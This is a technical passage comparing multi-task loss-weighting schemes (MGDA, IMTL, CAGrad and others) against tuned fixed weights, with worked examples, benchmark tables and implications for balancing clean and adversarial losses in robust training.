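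In robust training, a sweep over fixed loss weights can recover the whole front between the clean loss and the worst-case adversarial loss if the classifier is linear and its loss is convex, as the usual logistic loss is. For each fixed perturbation, the loss is then a convex function of the classifier's parameters. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex too.

Without convexity, the front can have a dent. Suppose only three models are possible, with these losses:

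| Model | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8w |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8w |

All three are Pareto optimal. B has a lower sum than A only if w is below 0.375, and a lower sum than C only if w is above 0.625. No w satisfies both conditions, so as w increases, the minimum switches from C to A at w = 0.5 and is never at B. B lies above the straight line from A to C in a plot of the two losses, and fixed weights can't reach points above that line.

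On a smooth front, a point in such a dent is still Pareto stationary, so some weighted sum of the losses has zero gradient there. But that sum decreases in both directions along the front, so gradient descent with those weights fixed moves away from the point after the slightest disturbance. MGDA can stop there because it recomputes the weights at every step.

A dent matters less if the user can combine models. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) suggest choosing at random between two trained networks for each input. Choosing A or C with equal probability gives average losses of 0.5 and 0.5, both lower than B's. This also works for an adversarial loss, because in the worst case the attacker knows which network will answer, and the expected loss is then the average of the two networks' adversarial losses. B is therefore useful only to someone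 who needs a single, predictable network.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when fixed weights miss part of the front for a simple two-layer linear network. It has a shared layer with q units, followed by one output for each of k regression tasks. If q is at least k, all tasks can reach their lowest training loss together, so the front is a single point, which any positive weights reach. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the shared units. For q = 1 and q = k − 1, the achievable losses form several curved surfaces, and fixed weights can miss Pareto-optimal points where the surfaces cross.

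For q = 1, an exact test uses the best linear predictions for each task. Fixed weights reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' predictions can make every pairwise inner product nonnegative. Otherwise they miss part of it, under mild assumptions about the front's shape. Two tasks always pass, because flipping one sign makes a negative inner product positive. Three tasks fail if one or all three of the inner products are negative, since each flip changes the sign of two of them. For randomly drawn predictions, the chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of tasks.

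Hu and colleagues experimented with three tasks that fail the test, predicting three torques of a robot from its movements. They tried 100,000 random sets of fixed weights, and the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

This is the clearest evidence that MGDA can find solutions that a sweep of fixed weights cannot. It comes from a linear network with one shared unit, and the theorem does not show the same problem for two tasks. Clean and adversarial losses make two tasks, but they fall outside the theorem's setting, so a deep network trained on them could still have a non-convex Pareto front.

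### The comparisons of 2022

In 2022, two groups independently retested the main schemes against better-tuned baselines. Kurin and colleagues compared equal weights with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, GradDrop (which randomly drops gradient entries whose signs conflict) and random loss weighting, which draws new task weights at each step. Their benchmarks were classifying two overlapping digits, predicting the 40 CelebA attributes, segmentation and depth estimation on Cityscapes street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. They tuned weight decay separately for each method on CelebA, chose models on validation data and reported results on test data.

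No scheme consistently beat equal weights, and most confidence intervals overlapped. On the robot tasks, where earlier papers had found PCGrad better, equal weights matched it after standard changes such as a larger replay buffer and better reward scaling. All IMTL runs on these tasks crashed, probably because nothing limits the size of its weights.

Xin and colleagues tested the stronger baseline, a sweep of fixed weights. They trained networks to translate English into French and one other language, and compared the sweep with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, random weighting and GradNorm, which balances the lengths of the task gradients. With Chinese or German as the second language, every scheme gave results on the Pareto front traced by the sweep. The schemes' computed weights barely changed in most runs, so those runs in effect used fixed weights.

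Their CelebA results show how much the training details matter. They collected error rates from earlier papers and added their own. The table gives some of these rates, as percentages averaged over the 40 attributes.

| Source of the figures | Weighted sum | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | not tested |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |
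| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73 | 9.24 | 8.89 |

MGDA was ahead by 1.4 points in the paper that introduced it to deep multi-task learning, but behind in both later studies. In Xin and colleagues' runs, the weighted sum's error was 0.5 points lower on validation images than on test images, a larger difference than between any two methods on the test images. Reporting validation results, or copying a rival method's error rate from elsewhere, can easily produce an apparent improvement of this size.

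The two studies' findings on Cityscapes can both be right, though they seem to disagree. The segmentation loss on this dataset is about ten times larger than the depth loss. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, but they compared them only with the specialized schemes. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, most of the best models gave segmentation a weight below 0.2, and the specialized schemes also did much worse than well-chosen fixed weights.

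### Schemes as regularizers

Kurin and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that the schemes may themselves regularize training, so equal weights would need more added regularization to match them. Training with equal weights can settle only where the gradient of the summed loss is zero. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, IMTL at these and other points, and PCGrad wherever two task gradients point in opposite directions. All three can therefore stop before the summed loss reaches a minimum, which limits overfitting much as early stopping does. With more than two tasks, PCGrad also processes the gradients in random order, and the added noise can have a similar effect.

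Kurin and colleagues checked this by removing all regularization from the CelebA experiment. Equal weights then overfitted sooner than the schemes, but their best epoch was about as accurate. With a small amount of weight decay, training with equal weights behaved much like training with a scheme. Late in training, the gradient of the summed loss was largest under MGDA and IMTL, which confirms that they had stopped further from its minimum. Without regularization, equal weights and most of the schemes drove every task's training loss close to its lowest possible value, so conflict between the tasks did not prevent the network from learning them.

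They offer this as only part of the explanation, and Xin and colleagues found a case where the schemes regularized badly. Their English–Romanian data had 0.6 million training sentences, against 41 million for English–French. A sampling split near 30:70 gave the best test results on both languages. The schemes stayed close to equal weights and did much worse. In this experiment, very unequal amounts of data favoured tuned fixed weights, although such imbalance is sometimes cited as a reason to use a specialized scheme.

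### Harder problems

Gama and Grassi (2025) argue in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* that the 2022 benchmarks were too easy. They started from Kurin and colleagues' Cityscapes setup and made it harder in steps. With two tasks, IMTL and equal weights did about equally well, even with a smaller encoder. IMTL did better once they added a third task, telling individual objects apart, and its lead grew when they raised the number of segmentation classes from 7 to 19.

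They also tested a digit problem in which the network classifies one digit and redraws the other, and QM9, a dataset with 11 molecular properties to predict. The table gives the average percentage change in performance relative to single-task networks, so higher is better.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one to classify and one to redraw | −8.95 | −3.25 | −2.14 |
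| Cityscapes, three tasks | −5.31 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| QM9, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.66 | −53.62 |

The schemes clearly beat equal weights here, but an average can hide a trade-off. On the digit problem, equal weights lowered performance by 1.0% on classification and 16.9% on redrawing, while the best scheme, CAGrad, lowered it by 1.7% and 2.6%. CAGrad looks for an update close to the average gradient that still helps the task that gains least. Most users would prefer its result, although equal weights did better on classification. On QM9, where the gap was largest, Gama and Grassi used no regularization and tried only three learning rates, so part of the gap may come from the weaker setup that Kurin and colleagues had criticised.

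Gama and Grassi link the schemes' advantage to lower agreement between gradients, which they measured as the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights kept up, 0.45 on the harder versions of Cityscapes and 0.3 on QM9. But this measure falls as tasks are added, even when none of them conflict. For k unrelated gradients of equal length, the cosine is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven. The values for the easiest problems and for QM9 are therefore what unrelated tasks would produce.

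Gama and Grassi ran a scheme, averaged the weights it settled on, and trained again with those weights held constant. The fixed weights nearly matched the best scheme on all three problems, which suggests that such schemes help mostly by finding good weights, and much less by changing them during training. Finding good weights by search is impractical with many tasks. Trying five values for each of QM9's ten free weights would require almost ten million runs. The averaged weights were also less reliable, and one set for QM9 gave results from about −50% to −95%.

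Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, did search for fixed weights directly, on two image datasets with four and five tasks. The table again gives the average percentage change relative to single-task networks. ResNet-50 is a larger encoder than ResNet-18.

| Method | NYUD-v2, ResNet-18 | PASCAL-Context, ResNet-18 | NYUD-v2, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
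| Equal weights | −2.93 | −4.04 | −0.22 |
| Searched fixed weights | −0.15 | −2.64 | +0.60 |
| MGDA | −2.85 | −7.19 | +0.21 |
| PCGrad | −2.90 | −3.41 | +0.67 |
| Nash-MTL | +0.35 | −2.40 | +0.62 |
| FairGrad | +0.59 | −3.12 | +0.76 |

Nash-MTL treats the choice of update as a bargain between the tasks, and FairGrad generalises this idea. Only Nash-MTL beat the searched weights in all three columns, by at most half a point, while MGDA did worse than them in every column. On NYUD-v2, searching for weights gained 2.8 points with the smaller encoder and 0.8 with the larger one. About two-thirds of the 2.8-point gain came from edge detection, which had performed badly under equal weights.

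Guo and colleagues attribute the imbalance between tasks more to the lengths of their gradients than to the angles between them. Simply scaling each loss according to its gradient's length worked about as well as the full search. When the losses have very different scales, this scaling can be added to the baseline with little extra compute.

Specialized schemes are easiest to justify when there are many unlike tasks, their losses differ greatly in scale, and searching for good fixed weights is impractical. They clearly beat equal weights under those conditions, but their lead over good fixed weights is small or absent in most of these experiments.

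### The optimizer is part of the baseline

Most of these networks are trained with optimizers other than plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a parameter's gradient is ten times smaller at every step, the average and the square root both shrink tenfold, so the step stays almost the same.

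Under Adam, the weight on a task's loss hardly affects the steps of that task's head, because the head receives a gradient only from that loss and Adam cancels the gradient's overall scale. Under plain gradient descent, a weight of 0.1 makes the head's steps ten times smaller than a weight of 1 does. In the encoder, Adam cancels only the overall scale of the combined gradient, so the ratio between the weights still matters. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that scaling a task's gradients has no real effect if each task has its own Adam optimizer. Weights tuned under one optimizer therefore need retuning under another.

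The choice of optimizer can matter more than the choice of scheme. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared Adam with gradient descent with momentum on two datasets and two architectures, trying ten learning rates for each method. No specialized scheme trained with gradient descent dominated equal weights trained with Adam in any of the four settings.

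They also repeated a small test problem on which the CAGrad paper had shown equal weights getting stuck. At the original learning rate of 0.001, equal weights with Adam failed to reach the best point within 100,000 steps, while CAGrad reached it in 57,700. At a learning rate of 0.1, equal weights reached it in 709 steps and CAGrad in 802.

Momentum is a running average of past gradients, and at the usual setting the newest gradient contributes only a tenth of it. A scheme may therefore compute an update that harms no task, while the step the optimizer takes can still harm one. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Cityscapes with Adam and a newer optimizer, Muon, in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*. The table gives the average worsening relative to single-task networks, in per cent, so negative values are improvements.

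| Scheme | Adam, usual momentum | Adam, no momentum | Muon, usual momentum | Muon, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 7.29 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 33.35 |
| CAGrad | 12.38 | 9.11 | −2.37 | 120.78 |
| Nash-MTL | 24.87 | 20.68 | −4.22 | 92.93 |
| FairGrad | 4.23 | 2.38 | 6.04 | 55.87 |

Zhou, Cao and colleagues write that lower momentum consistently improves results, but in their own results, removing momentum helped all four schemes with Adam and made all four much worse with Muon. At the usual momentum, switching from Adam to Muon moved FairGrad from best to worst and Nash-MTL from worst to best.

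Muon treats each layer's averaged gradient as a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, to about 1. Suppose two tasks' gradients are diagonal matrices, one with diagonal entries 10 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1. A small step against their sum lowers the first loss 100 times as much as the second. Muon replaces the sum with a matrix whose diagonal entries are both 1, and the ratio falls to 10. Muon therefore does some of the balancing that specialized schemes are meant to do, but it doesn't remove the conflict when two tasks' gradients have opposite signs in the same entry.

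Equal weighting with Muon is thus an important baseline, but Zhou, Cao and colleagues left it out of their comparison. *MOON* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scheme that chooses the task weights to suit Muon's way of measuring gradients, and reports consistent improvements. In a later comparison on overlapping digits, *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi, 2026) reports 87.75% accuracy for equal weights with Muon, 87.47% for MOON and 85.45% for MGDA with Muon.

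Chayti and colleagues' own scheme reached 90.54% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 90.5% when they changed the task weights' adaptation speed by a factor of 100, so much of its lead probably comes from other parts of the setup. They also tuned it on validation data specifically for this comparison.

### What carries over to adversarial training

None of these experiments used adversarial training or measured robust accuracy, so they can't show that equal weights are good enough for robust models or that a specialized scheme would improve them. They do show that a method can seem better only because the baseline was badly tuned, which can happen just as easily in robust training.

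For a single classifier, the results give some reason to expect only small gains from specialized schemes. The clean and adversarial losses use the same formula and the same number of images, and with only two losses, a sweep has to vary just one weight. Specialized schemes did best under different conditions. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that having several loss terms on one task is not in itself a reason to combine their gradients with a special scheme. An auxiliary task with a different kind of loss, such as depth estimation, is closer to the cases where equal weights performed worse.

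A robust baseline should include separately tuned weight decay and early stopping, with the stopping point chosen by accuracy on attacked validation images. Otherwise a scheme that only regularizes the network could look like a better way of resolving gradient conflict. The sweep should also include purely adversarial training, which gives the clean loss a weight of zero. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiment, that setting gave higher robust accuracy than an equal mix. A scheme could therefore beat equal weights on robust accuracy just by shifting weight towards the adversarial loss.

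## Recomputing the task weights at every step with MGDA and IMTL

A sweep of fixed weights needs a training run for every weighting, but MGDA and IMTL need only one run because they recompute the task weights from the current gradients at every step. Both take a weighted sum of the task gradients on the shared parameters, with weights that add up to 1, and move the parameters in the opposite direction. MGDA uses the weights that make this combined gradient as short as possible, while IMTL uses weights that give it an equal component in the direction of each task's gradient.

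### The shortest combination of the gradients

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, introduced MGDA as a general way to minimise several smooth functions at once, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks. For task gradients g1, ..., gm, it solves

minimise ‖α1g1 + ... + αmgm‖², where every α is at least 0 and they add up to 1.

The convex combinations of the gradients form their convex hull. For two gradients drawn as arrows from the origin, the hull is the line segment between their tips. MGDA finds the point d in the hull nearest to the origin and uses it as the update.

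If d is zero, a convex combination of the gradients is zero, so the network is at a Pareto-stationary point and the shared parameters stop changing. Otherwise, a small step against d lowers every loss. To see why, move from d a small fraction t of the way towards any task gradient gi. The new point is still in the hull, and its squared length is

‖d‖² + 2t · d·(gi − d) + t²‖gi − d‖².

For small t the last term is negligible, so if d·(gi − d) were negative, the new vector would be shorter than d. That is impossible because d is the shortest vector in the hull. So d·gi is at least ‖d‖² for every task, and a step of size η lowers every loss by at least about η‖d‖².

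For a task with a positive weight, the inner product of gi and d is exactly ‖d‖², because one can also move from d directly away from gi without leaving the hull. The losses of all such tasks therefore fall by the same amount. *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization* likewise describes the rates of decrease as "often equal by construction".

With two tasks, the squared length of αg1 + (1 − α)g2 is a quadratic function of α, and its minimum is at

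α = (g2 − g1)·g2 / ‖g1 − g2‖².

If the result is below 0 or above 1, MGDA uses 0 or 1, respectively. For the earlier pair g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), the formula gives 6/26, so the weights are 0.23 and 0.77 and the update is (0.154, 0.769). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.615. With a step size of 0.1, both losses fall by about 0.06, whereas equal weights lower loss 1 by 0.6 and raise loss 2 by 0.1. MGDA avoids the rise in loss 2, but the sum of the losses falls by only 0.12 instead of 0.5.

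Désidéri proved that MGDA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, 2018) showed that gradient descent has the same worst-case convergence rates on several objectives as on one. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect MGDA to train faster than a weighted sum.

### More tasks and the shortcut through shared features

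With three or more tasks there is no such simple formula, so Sener and Koltun use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. It needs only the inner products between the task gradients, which for 40 tasks is a table of 1,600 numbers however large the network is. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the task whose gradient has the smallest inner product with the current combination.
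3. Use the two-task formula to find the shortest point on the line between the current combination and that gradient, and adjust the weights to match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights barely change or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Suppose the example pair gains a third gradient, g3 = (0, 2). Equal weights give (1, 1). Its inner product with g2 is 0, the smallest of the three, so the first round moves towards g2. The point nearest the origin on the segment from (1, 1) to g2 is (0, 1), which corresponds to weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 on g1, g2 and g3. The next round moves towards g1 and gives weights of about 0.22, 0.63 and 0.16. Further rounds approach 0.23, 0.77 and 0. Task 3 gets no weight in the limit, yet its loss falls the most, because the combination of the other two gradients points in nearly the same direction as g3.

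Most of the extra computation comes from calculating a separate gradient for every task. Sener and Koltun avoid most of it by using gradients with respect to the shared features that the encoder outputs. By the chain rule, the length of the combined parameter gradient is at most the length of the combined feature gradient times a factor that doesn't depend on the task weights. They therefore choose the weights that minimise the length of the combined feature gradient, then run a single backward pass through the encoder with those weights. On the 40 CelebA tasks, this reduced training time from 430 hours to 16 and average error from 8.33% to 8.25%.

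They also state a theorem about this shortcut. If the encoder's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the parameters) has full rank, the update either is zero at a Pareto-stationary point or lowers every loss. The claim about stationarity is correct, but the update can raise a loss. Suppose an encoder has two parameters and features z1 = θ1 and z2 = 2θ1 + θ2, and the feature gradients of the two tasks are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The shortest combination of these gradients has equal weights. The parameter gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, −1), and their average is (1, 0), which has inner product −1 with the gradient of task 2, so loss 2 rises. MGDA on the parameter gradients would use weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and lower both losses.

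The shortcut is even less suitable for the clean and adversarial losses of one classifier. The clean loss depends only on the features of the clean images, and the adversarial loss only on those of the perturbed images. When these features are concatenated, each loss has a zero gradient on the other's features, so the inner product of the two gradients is always zero. The shortcut therefore does not account for any conflict between the losses and weights them only by the lengths of their feature gradients. The parameter gradients are the better choice here, since computing them separately for the two losses adds hardly any computation.

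### Equal projections with IMTL

*Towards Impartial Multi-Task Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines IMTL-G, which sets the task weights for the shared parameters, with IMTL-L, which rescales the losses.

IMTL-G first divides each gradient by its length to get a unit vector ui. It then looks for a combination d = α1g1 + ... + αmgm, with weights that add up to 1, whose projections on all the unit vectors are equal:

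d·u1 = d·u2 = ... = d·um.

This is a system of linear equations, so it needs no iterative search. With two tasks, the weights are inversely proportional to the gradient lengths, and d bisects the angle between the gradients.

In the example, the gradient lengths are 4 and 1.41, so the weights are in the ratio 1/4 to 1/1.41, which gives 0.26 and 0.74. The update is (0.306, 0.739), and its projection on each unit gradient is 0.306. With a step size of 0.1, loss 1 falls by 0.12 and loss 2 by 0.04. Although the projections are equal, each loss falls in proportion to the length of its own gradient, while under MGDA both fall by the same amount.

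Multiplying a loss by a positive constant changes the length of its gradient but not its direction, so the direction of IMTL-G's update stays the same. This helps when the scale of a loss is arbitrary, for instance because the loss could be either summed or averaged over pixels.

With two tasks, IMTL-G's update lowers both losses unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. With three tasks, this guarantee fails because the weights can be negative. The gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) do not conflict, but the only vector in the plane with equal projections on all three is zero, so IMTL-G would stop. Hu and colleagues, in their framework for combining gradients, give a worse case in which the update conflicts with all three gradients. The equal-projection condition determines the update's direction only up to sign, and requiring the weights to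 add up to 1 can select the wrong sign. Such cases may be rare in practice, since Liu, Li and colleagues report that the weights stayed positive throughout training.

IMTL-L gives each task a trainable number s and replaces its loss L with

eˢL − s.

The derivative with respect to s is eˢL − 1, so gradient descent moves s towards the value at which the scaled loss eˢL equals 1. A loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, and a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.5. Without the term −s, training could lower the scaled loss by shrinking the weight towards zero. If s were always at its best value, eˢL − s would equal 1 + ln L, so IMTL-L roughly minimises the sum of the logarithms of the losses. A task's weight grows without limit as its loss approaches zero.

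Kurin and colleagues point out that adding IMTL-L to IMTL-G changes only the length of the update on the shared parameters, though it also affects the task-specific heads. The clean and adversarial losses of one classifier share all its parameters, including the head, so in this case IMTL-L changes only the step size.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the methods on three Cityscapes tasks. To see how much the scale of a loss matters, they also multiplied the segmentation loss by 10 before applying some of the methods. For segmentation, the table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions (higher is better). For locating objects and estimating disparity, a measure of depth, it gives the error in pixels (lower is better).

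| Method | Segmentation | Object error | Disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 76.67 | 21.61 | 4.18 |
| Equal weights | 58.99 | 18.13 | 3.51 |
| MGDA | 76.56 | 53.14 | 6.64 |
| MGDA, segmentation loss × 10 | 72.35 | 29.38 | 3.34 |
| IMTL-G | 76.52 | 16.61 | 3.00 |
| IMTL-G, segmentation loss × 10 | 76.06 | 17.52 | 3.02 |
| IMTL-L only | 76.89 | 16.69 | 2.94 |
| IMTL-G and IMTL-L | 77.00 | 15.96 | 2.91 |

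IMTL-G clearly beat equal weights on all three tasks and was far less sensitive to the scale of the loss than MGDA. But IMTL-L alone did almost as well as the full method, and it needs no separate gradient for each task. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from correcting the scales of the losses. A sweep of fixed weights could also have corrected them, but Liu, Li and colleagues did not include one.

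### Why MGDA gives small gradients the most weight

MGDA combines the task gradients into the shortest vector in their convex hull. The hull contains every task gradient, so this vector can't be longer than the shortest gradient, and MGDA keeps it short by giving long gradients little weight. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is ten times longer than the other, MGDA gives the longer one a weight of about 0.01 and the shorter one about 0.99, because the weights are inversely proportional to the squared lengths. IMTL-G would give them weights of about 0.09 and 0.91.

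When the gradients point in similar directions, the longer one can get zero weight. For (4, 0) and (1, 1), the formula gives a value outside the range from 0 to 1, so MGDA uses (1, 1) alone, even though the gradients don't conflict. Both losses still fall. When the gradients do conflict, both weights are always positive.

A task's gradient can be small because its loss has a small scale. In Liu, Li and colleagues' experiments on the indoor scenes of NYUv2, surface normals had the smallest gradients. MGDA predicted them better than equal weights did, with an average cosine between predicted and true directions of 0.888 compared with 0.868. But its segmentation score was lower, at 49.4% compared with 57.4%.

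A nearly finished task also has a small gradient. Dong, Wu and colleagues explain in *GDOD* (2022) that MGDA then limits progress on an unfinished task to the small amount still possible on the nearly finished one. Suppose the gradients are (4, 0) and (0, 0.1), so the tasks do not interfere. With a step size of 0.1, equal weights lower loss 1 by 0.8 and loss 2 by 0.0005, while MGDA lowers each by only 0.001. If the second gradient reaches zero, the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops training the shared parameters, however high loss 1 is.

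This could be a problem for robust training. A network usually fits clean images more easily than perturbed ones, so the clean loss may approach its minimum first. MGDA would then shift weight to the clean loss and slow the improvement in robustness. If the adversarial gradient is smaller, MGDA would shift weight to the adversarial loss instead.

Small gradients are particularly harmful when only one task matters. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on a few labelled images, with two auxiliary tasks on unlabelled images. Adding MGDA to an existing method for choosing the auxiliary weights reduced accuracy from 67.1% to 49.3% with 500 labels, and from 81.4% to 60.8% with 2,000. The researchers attribute the drop to MGDA neglecting the main task. MGDA does not distinguish the main task from the auxiliary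 ones, so the same could happen when adversarial training includes an auxiliary task.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, argue that a task with many wrong labels tends to have a flatter loss and therefore a smaller gradient, so MGDA favours it. They corrupted 80% of the labels for one of two overlapping digits. Early in training, MGDA and IMTL both gave substantial weight to the corrupted task, and accuracy on the other digit suffered. Equal weights did nearly as well as He and colleagues' own scheme on this problem. But on a harder set of four image-classification tasks, most adaptive schemes did better than equal weights when the labels were partly wrong. When one task's labels were completely random, every adaptive scheme except He and colleagues' own failed.

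Dividing each gradient by its length before running MGDA stops it from giving more weight to smaller gradients. With two tasks, the resulting update has the same direction as IMTL-G's.

### How mini-batch noise distorts the weights

MGDA's guarantee assumes exact gradients, but training uses mini-batch estimates. This causes no bias with equal weights, because the average of the noisy task gradients equals the true average in expectation. MGDA's weights, however, depend on the squared lengths of the gradients, which noise inflates. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) points out that this biases the weights and therefore the direction of the update.

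The bias can be large enough to undo the guarantee. Suppose the noise makes the squared length of each gradient in the example ten times larger, from 16 and 2 to 160 and 20. If the noise in the two gradients is independent, their inner product stays near −4, and the weight on task 1 becomes

(20 + 4) / (160 + 20 + 8) = 0.13

instead of 0.23. The noise in the update itself averages out, which leaves (−0.36, 0.87). With a step size of 0.1, loss 1 now rises by about 0.14 on average and loss 2 falls by about 0.12. MGDA has replaced a harmful step for task 2 with a harmful step for task 1.

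IMTL-G is unaffected in this example because, with two tasks, its weights depend only on the ratio of the gradient lengths, and both lengths grow by the same factor. Unequal noise does distort the weights. If only g2 is noisy and its squared length grows to 20, the weights become 0.53 and 0.47, and loss 2 rises on average. Noise in a task's mini-batch gradients thus reduces that task's weight, whereas the flatter loss that He and colleagues describe increases it. Which effect is stronger for a badly labelled task probably depends on the batch size.

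Using larger batches or averaging gradients over several batches reduces the bias. In the example where both gradients are noisy, averaging each over 100 mini-batches brings the weight on task 1 back to 0.22, and both losses fall again. But the network changes during those 100 steps, so the older gradients are partly out of date. *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes MoCo as a correction for MGDA's bias. MoCo uses a running estimate of each gradient, similar to momentum, and a regularization term.

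Noise may also explain why the shortcut through shared features did not reduce accuracy in Sener and Koltun's experiments. They expect the feature gradients to have a smaller total error, and the weights to be more stable, because the features have thousands of dimensions while the parameters number in the millions. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Between the average gradient and MGDA

CAGrad, the scheme that Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced, balances the average gradient g0 against the task that gains least:

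maximise over d the smallest of d·g1, ..., d·gm, subject to ‖d − g0‖ ≤ c‖g0‖.

The setting c limits how far the update may move from the average. In practice, CAGrad searches for task weights instead of searching directly over d, which has as many entries as the network has shared parameters. It finds the convex combination gw that minimises gw·g0 + c‖g0‖‖gw‖, and then uses

d = g0 + c‖g0‖ · gw/‖gw‖.

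At c = 0, the update is the average gradient. As c grows, the term with ‖gw‖ dominates, and gw approaches MGDA's shortest combination. The table shows the updates for the example pair, and its last two columns give the approximate change in each loss with a step size of 0.1.

| c | Update | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.50, 0.50) | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | (1.28, 0.72) | −0.51 | +0.06 |
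| 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | (0.61, 1.39) | −0.24 | −0.08 |

Loss 2 stops rising once c is above 0.45. If g1 were ten times longer, c would have to exceed 0.69. CAGrad therefore does not guarantee that every loss falls, and a suitable c depends on how unequal the gradients are. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) identifies the same weakness and presents a variant that adapts to the imbalance between gradients.

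Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that for c below 1, CAGrad converges to points where the gradient of the average loss is zero. In that range, CAGrad therefore takes a different path from training with equal weights but has the same set of possible stopping points.

The experiments suggest an intermediate setting can be better than either extreme. The table gives the average percentage worsening relative to separate networks, so lower is better. All the multi-task methods used the same architecture. Uncertainty weighting learns one weight per loss and needs no separate task gradients.

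| Method | NYUv2 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.59 | 22.60 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.2 | 1.55 | 13.69 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 0.20 | 11.64 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | −2.29 | 10.74 |
| MGDA | 1.38 | 44.14 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.75 | 9.48 |

MGDA beat equal weights on NYUv2 but was about twice as bad as equal weights on Cityscapes. CAGrad beat equal weights on both datasets at every setting shown. But uncertainty weighting beat CAGrad on Cityscapes, and on NYUv2 it was only about half a point behind CAGrad at c = 0.4, the setting Liu, Liu and colleagues had selected. As in the IMTL experiments, adjusting the loss scales achieved much of the improvement.

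When two task gradients have equal lengths, all these schemes give the same update direction as equal weights. Gama and Grassi prove this for CAGrad and IMTL-G, and MGDA's formula gives α = 1/2 whatever the angle between the gradients. The step size may still differ. So for a clean and an adversarial loss, these schemes change the direction of training only if one gradient is longer than the other, even when the angle between them is large. It therefore makes sense to measure both lengths before adopting such a scheme.

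### Whether reaching a Pareto-stationary point is an advantage

Sener and Koltun argue that minimising a weighted sum makes sense only when the tasks do not compete, and they present the search for Pareto-optimal solutions as the alternative. For a deep network, however, MGDA guarantees only Pareto stationarity, a weaker property that training with equal weights, or any other fixed positive weights, also offers. Dividing the weights by their sum turns the gradient of the weighted sum into a convex combination of the task gradients, so any point where that gradient is zero is Pareto stationary, whatever the shape of the losses.

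Conversely, every point where MGDA can stop is also a stationary point of some fixed weighted sum of the task losses. MGDA stops only at Pareto-stationary points, where some convex combination of the task gradients is zero, and the coefficients of that combination serve as the fixed weights. MGDA and fixed weighting differ in which of these points they reach.

*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) illustrates this difference for IMTL-G with two losses that depend on parameters x and y:

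L1 = x² + (y − 1)² and L2 = x² + (y + 1)².

Every point with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 is Pareto optimal. If the methods start from x = 1 and y = 0.9 and take very small steps, they end at different points on this segment.

| Method | End point (x, y) | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CAGrad, c below 1 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMTL-G | (0, 0.57) | 0.18 | 2.47 |
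| MGDA | (0, 0.9) | 0.01 | 3.61 |

MGDA moves straight to the line and keeps its initial y value, because the shortest combination of these two gradients has no y component, so its end point depends entirely on where it starts. Equal weights reach (0, 0) from any starting point. None of these end points dominates another. Training with a fixed weight of 0.95 on loss 1 reaches MGDA's end point, and a fixed weight of about 0.79 reaches IMTL-G's.

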